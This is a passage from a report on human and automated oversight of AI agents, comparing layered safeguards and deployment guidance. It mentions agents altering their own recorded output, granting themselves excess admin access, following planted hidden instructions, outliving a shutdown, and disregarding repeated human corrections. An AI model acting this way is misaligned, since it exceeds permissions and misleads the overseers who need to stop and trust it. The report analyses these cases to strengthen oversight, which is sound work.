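| Access limits (stop 3 in 5) | 0.51 | 0.41 (stop 1 in 5) | 0.10 (stop 4 in 5) |
| Check (misses 17%) | 1.20 | 0.84 (misses 70%) | 0.08 (misses 7%) |
| Approver (catches 50%) | 0.41 | 0.39 (catches 5%) | 0.04 (catches 90%) |
| Backups (undo 90%) | 2.04 | 1.02 (undo 50%) | 0.02 (undo 99%) |

Backups matter most in this example, followed by the check. Removing the approver only doubles the harm, and an approver who catches 5% is hardly better than none. But replacing the approver with one who catches 90% would reduce lasting harm by four-fifths. Halving what any one layer lets through always halves the total, so an operator should start with the layer that is easiest to improve this way.

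However, backups don't prevent disruption. About two damaging actions a year still reach the database, and each time somebody has to notice the damage and restore the data. DataTalks.Club waited a day to get its data back.

The calculation also assumes, probably too optimistically, that each layer works equally well on whatever the previous one lets through. The access limits may mostly stop blatant actions that the check would have caught anyway, such as deleting a whole table. If the check missed 40% of the subtler actions that remain, lasting harm would rise from 0.2 to about 0.5 a year.

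The protection also depends on the type of harm. If one in five of the dangerous attempts would leak customer data instead of destroying it, backups would not help with those 12 attempts a year. The same access limits, check and approver would let through about 0.4 leaks a year, and the total would rise to almost 0.6. For an agent with access to sensitive data, the operator would gain more from restricting what it can read and where it can send data than from better backups.

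Finally, one cause that makes several layers fail together can undo much of their benefit. Suppose that in one attempt in 50 the agent finds an administrator's password that lets it both bypass the access limits and delete the backups. That happens only 1.2 times a year, and the check and the approver still stop most of those attempts, but the rest add 0.1 incidents a year and raise the total by half, from 0.2 to 0.3. If the company kept its backups under a separate account that the password couldn't open, the total would fall to about 0.21.

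## What does deployment guidance tell operators to do?

Published guidance for companies that run agents covers the same layers: limits on access, detectors, human approval, and ways to stop an agent or undo its work. All of it recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible. It differs on whether a person must approve every consequential action or a detector can approve most of them and leave people the exceptions. Very little of the guidance is law, and the EU's rule on human oversight, Article 14 of its AI Act, does not apply yet.

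### Who has to follow it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the providers who develop "high-risk" AI systems to ensure that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act defines high-risk mainly by purpose. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and some police work, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

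These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. The EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III as 2 December 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for Annex I. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the affected obligations.

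Many high-stakes deployments will remain outside these rules. An agent that can wipe a company's customer database could do serious harm, but the act doesn't class it as high-risk unless its purpose is on one of the lists. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, even if it had no permission to change anything.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the US government to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes as voluntary. The commitments do not apply to the many other companies that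 run agents.

The remaining guidance is advisory. The Australian Signals Directorate produced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other cyber-security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and they call it general material, not legal advice. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. Singapore's framework for agents, from IMDA, is also voluntary. Its current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June.

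The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023, before companies used agents widely. It describes outcomes, such as processes for human oversight being defined, assessed and documented, and leaves each organisation to choose its methods.

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026), a framework for systems in which several agents interact. It describes possible controls for each kind of failure but leaves the choice to the operator, stating that the framework "does not prescribe specific controls".

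OWASP is a community of security specialists best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new list of risks for applications built on language models. It checked its experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power than its task needs, ranked third. OWASP's lists are not binding unless, for example, a customer writes them into a contract.

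Developers' advice doesn't bind their customers either, but their default settings take effect even if nobody reads the advice. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August, it changed the way many people's agents work more directly than any of the public guidance could.

### Five points of comparison

The table below covers the guidance that addresses most of the five points. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows include product behavior as well as advice. The OWASP row draws on LatticeFlow AI's mapping and the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. The mapping lists controls for each risk on OWASP's separate list for agents, and ACS covers enforcing policies while an agent runs.

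| | Needs prior human approval | Limits on access | What detectors may decide alone | Reviewers' competence and workload | Stopping or undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High-stakes changes to live systems, as advice | Permission rules that apply before the check | Whether most other actions run | Fewer prompts, to save attention | Manual approval returns after repeated blocks |
| OpenAI | Continuing after the monitor pauses a session | A sandbox, with narrow exceptions | Whether an action may leave the sandbox; when to pause | Better tools for inspecting long sessions | Pausing or rolling back a deployment |
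| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | High-impact actions | Minimum privileges; temporary credentials for high-impact actions | Restricting an agent; approving moderate-stakes actions jointly | AI literacy and clear responsibility | Stopping when uncertain; rollback |
| NIST | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Assessing operators' proficiency | A way to deactivate the system |
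| IMDA | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Minimum tools and data | Halting an agent; refusing when no approver is available | Expertise, training, and audits of approvals | Halting for urgent alerts; fallback systems |
| Reid and colleagues | High-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence actions | Narrower permissions at each handover | Low-risk, reversible actions | A maximum load per reviewer | Authority to stop, revoke access and roll back |
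| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Destructive operations | Minimum permissions for each tool | Enforcing set policies | A warning about persuasive explanations | Control while the agent runs |
| Article 14 | Only some uses of remote biometric identification, which two people must confirm | Not specified | Not specified | Competence, training and authority, under Article 26 | Overriding the output; halting the system safely |

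Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but for most systems it doesn't require anyone to approve an action beforehand. An operator could comply while letting a detector approve nearly every action, as long as the people in charge could understand the system's limits and stop it.

Deployment guidance agrees most closely on limiting agents' access. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* points out that an agent can be "working as designed" and still do things a person would probably refuse, for instance because its permissions are too broad. In an incident at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's check detected the mismatch, but the company would not have had to rely on that check if the agent had lacked permission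 to grant the role.

IMDA prefers limits that the system enforces to instructions for the agent, because an agent may ignore or forget an instruction. Google's tests with Singapore's government, which IMDA describes, support this preference. The testers planted hidden instructions for agents that operate a web browser, and in some runs these led the agent to open arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted sites, enforced by the browser or network, would block those addresses even when the agent follows the hidden instruction. The cyber-security agencies add that agents should not be able to write to their own logs, a sensible rule given that OpenAI's agents altered some recorded output.

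The public guidance more readily supports using detectors to stop actions than to approve them. The agencies recommend automatic restrictions on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, and IMDA recommends refusing by default when nobody is available to approve. A mistaken refusal usually causes a delay, whereas a mistaken approval can lead to the loss of a database. An abrupt stop can also do damage, so an operator should check that a job can be stopped safely before letting a detector stop it.

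### Approval for every consequential action, or only for exceptions

The cyber-security agencies are stricter. They recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and oppose any "high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". Their examples include resetting systems, connecting to outside networks and deleting critical records. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

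The agencies' main reason is that one unexpected decision can cause severe damage. Agents misread what people want, and attackers can redirect them. The agencies also consider current tests too narrow and too sensitive to small changes to validate an agent's security reliably. Until tests and standards improve, the agencies prefer slower work that is easier to reverse. They also ask operators to assign responsibility for errors clearly, which is easier if a particular person approved the action.

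Anthropic argues that a detector should approve routine actions and block risky ones, and that the user should step in only when the agent can't find a safe way forward. It says people approve prompts by reflex, which its tests described earlier support. It also wants agents to work for longer without stopping. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests among business customers who have adopted auto mode, though some of that gain may be due to the kind of programmer who adopts a new feature early.

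AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and IMDA share part of Anthropic's argument. AWS calls it a common mistake to send every action to a person regardless of risk, because this tires reviewers and leads to "rubber-stamp approvals". IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale.

These objections apply to having a person approve every action, which the agencies don't ask for. Anthropic still advises manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The agencies and Anthropic therefore differ mainly over consequential actions that nobody has chosen in advance to review. Under the agencies' rule, the type of action triggers the review, so a person would see a request to delete critical records even if a detector classified it as safe. In auto mode, a deletion that the check wrongly classifies as safe can run without anyone seeing it.

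The agencies' rule suits high-stakes deployments better if the reviewers are careful. A reviewer who approves nearly everything, as Anthropic's paid testers did, adds delay and very little protection. An operator who can't provide careful reviewers would gain more by removing the agent's permission.

Auto mode may meet the agencies' requirement that the agent not decide when it needs approval, because a separate model applies a policy set by Anthropic and the operator. It breaks their rule on prior approval whenever that model allows a high-impact action without asking a human. Operators can reduce this conflict with deny rules. Engineers at Nuro use them to block the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

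Before auto mode existed, Nuro's Kai Zhou built a prototype that fell between the two positions. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack for approval. Zhou dropped the prototype when auto mode came out, so nobody knows how well its human reviewers would have handled the other 10%.

Each side's position also reflects its interests, since Anthropic benefits when agents do more work and the agencies don't bear the losses when agents do less.

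### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

The two sides agree on most of what makes an action risky. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Anthropic aims its check at actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". Both therefore consider whether anyone can undo the action and how far its effects reach. An operator could combine the two questions like this:

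| | Affects only the user's own work | Reaches other people or shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Runs without review, such as an edit to a file with saved versions | A detector decides, such as for moving a meeting |
| Hard to undo | A detector decides, after the system makes a backup | A person approves, such as for an outside email, a payment or a deletion on a shared server |

Sorting actions by whether they can be reversed makes human approval practical. In Anthropic's sample of customer traffic, about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a month would have 8,000 to review. At six minutes each, the reviews would take 800 hours, or the full-time work of five or six people. Reviewing all million actions would take 100,000 hours and more than 600 people. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions that reach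 other people would reduce the work further.

But the system that sorts the actions is also a kind of detector, and it too will miss some. If it wrongly classed 5% of those 8,000 actions as reversible, 400 a month would skip approval. To classify the branch deletion correctly, for instance, it would have to check who owns each branch and whether a copy exists elsewhere.

In Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, the need for approval depends mainly on the type of action. CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. A user can permanently approve a type of shell command for a project. To limit the risk of permanent approvals, CodeBuddy monitors commands for suspicious additions and can ask again about a pattern the user has already allowed.

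IMDA's list of checkpoints includes two that this kind of sorting could overlook. One is unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The other is a limit set by the user, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. The user may want to review such a purchase first even if it is easy to return.

Sequences of actions are harder to sort by risk, because a hundred small edits may each be easy to undo while their combined result is not. Operators who sort single actions therefore still need a trajectory monitor like the one OpenAI added for its long-running model. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then tuned it to interrupt less.

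Some organisations sort agents or deployments as well as actions. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, uses five levels of agency. Agents at low levels get a quick review, and those at the highest need software that enforces policy while they run. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave programming agents only to its own staff, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies in stages.

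A gradual rollout limits the damage agents can do while the operator learns how they behave. It is less informative about rare failures. After 10,000 actions without a serious error, the operator can rule out only error rates above about 3 in 10,000, and only for the kind of work done in the first stage. Good behavior on internal documents, for example, doesn't establish that an agent is safe on a payment system.

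### How much can each reviewer take on?

Reid and colleagues make the most specific proposal on workload. They suggest limiting the number of reviews per person for each risk level and time period. When requests exceed the limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

Suppose a proper review takes six minutes and a reviewer can do this work well for five hours a day. Each reviewer can then handle 50 requests a day, and four can handle 200. If the agents start sending 400, each review gets only three minutes unless the company acts. Under the proposal, the company would have to halve the agents' requests or add four reviewers, so the extra work would cause delay instead of hurried approvals.

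Reid and colleagues suggest detecting overload by tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often reviewers refuse or escalate them. IMDA recommends similar measures and suggests comparing reviewers to find those whose decisions differ sharply from the rest.

An operator can learn little from a low refusal rate without a rough estimate of how many requests should be refused. If 5% should be and a reviewer refuses only 1%, that reviewer is missing at least four-fifths of them. Very short response times are clearer evidence of a problem, since nobody can read a 300-word request in five seconds.

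The guidance conflicts on what reviewers should see. AWS warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, and cautions that an agent's stated reasoning may not explain what it did. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) describes cases in which "confident, polished explanations" led people to approve harmful actions.

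An operator can largely reconcile this advice by putting the consequences first and making the reasoning available to anyone who wants it. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, for example by saying that a command that copies a database will not change the original. Such explanations can be wrong if the model misunderstands the command, so facts that other software has checked are safer.

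Reviewers also need to know the subject. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge the result. Training at the recruitment company X0PA covers the agents' typical mistakes, such as misreading an unusual career path. Reid and colleagues would also have people make some decisions without an agent, so that reviewers don't lose the skills they need.

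Finally, an operator has to decide what happens when no reviewer answers. IMDA advises refusing the action, and the agencies want an uncertain agent to stop and pass the problem to a person. AWS warns that a request with no time limit and no second person to contact can hold up an agent indefinitely. An operator can combine this advice by sending the request to a backup reviewer after a set time and having the system refuse the action if that person doesn't answer either.

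### When several agents work together

In one of the cyber-security agencies' scenarios, a company uses an agent to install security updates. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Human approval is harder to apply when agents give one another instructions.

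An agent can misuse another agent's permissions in the same way. An agent that can't delete a table may ask one that can, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent narrower permissions than the agent that delegated the task to it, and rechecking its authority at every sensitive action. A single approval at the start of the task wouldn't be enough, because permissions may change while the agents work.

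When an operator shuts down an agent, any helper agents it started can keep running unless the shutdown reaches them. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the stop signal down the chain of agents and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails. Limiting the number of agents and their computing power would reduce the damage from any that keep running. OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July shows why an operator needs more than one of these safeguards.

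Stopping agents can work when correcting them fails. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which four agents were organising an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. The search ended only when a person stopped it.

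An operator's power to stop agents also depends on who governs them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs all the agents and can stop any of them.
- Several organisations share an environment and its rules, but each directly governs only its own agents.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

In a shared marketplace, for instance, a company can withdraw its own purchasing agent but may need the marketplace to suspend a supplier's agent. The company should arrange this before deployment, because the agents may complete thousands of transactions while it looks for the right person to call.

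The agencies also suggest having several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person's approval for high-stakes ones. The AI judges in Yang's tests tended to miss the same actions, so an operator who adopts this advice should first measure how often its own agents do.

### Oversight without proof that it works

Most of this guidance calls for human oversight but not for evidence of how many errors the overseers catch. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively and remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The earlier trial with trained physicians suggests that awareness may not be enough.

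The cyber-security agencies recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human review. Those tests measure the agent's ability and might not reveal a reviewer who approves everything. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions hold. This can confirm that a request reaches a person, but not that the person would refuse it. IMDA's audits of refusals and response times come closer to testing the reviewers, though they measure reviewers' behaviour and not their accuracy.

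Reid and colleagues propose testing reviewers directly by planting test cases in the approval queue. Their framework prescribes nothing, so an operator can follow all the binding rules and most of the voluntary ones without ever learning its reviewers' miss rate. The minimum controls due in January under the White House accord could include such a test, but the commitment covers only six companies.

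Operators can also use past cases to estimate how much reviewers miss. Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge a set of past actions with enough time and resources, then comparing their judgements with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. Suppose the unhurried group examines 200 old requests and finds 20 that reviewers should have refused. If the original reviewers refused only 12 of those, they missed 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, but even 19% would be too high for an operator to rely on approval alone for an action that nobody can undo. The comparison can't reveal dangers that the unhurried group also failed to recognise.
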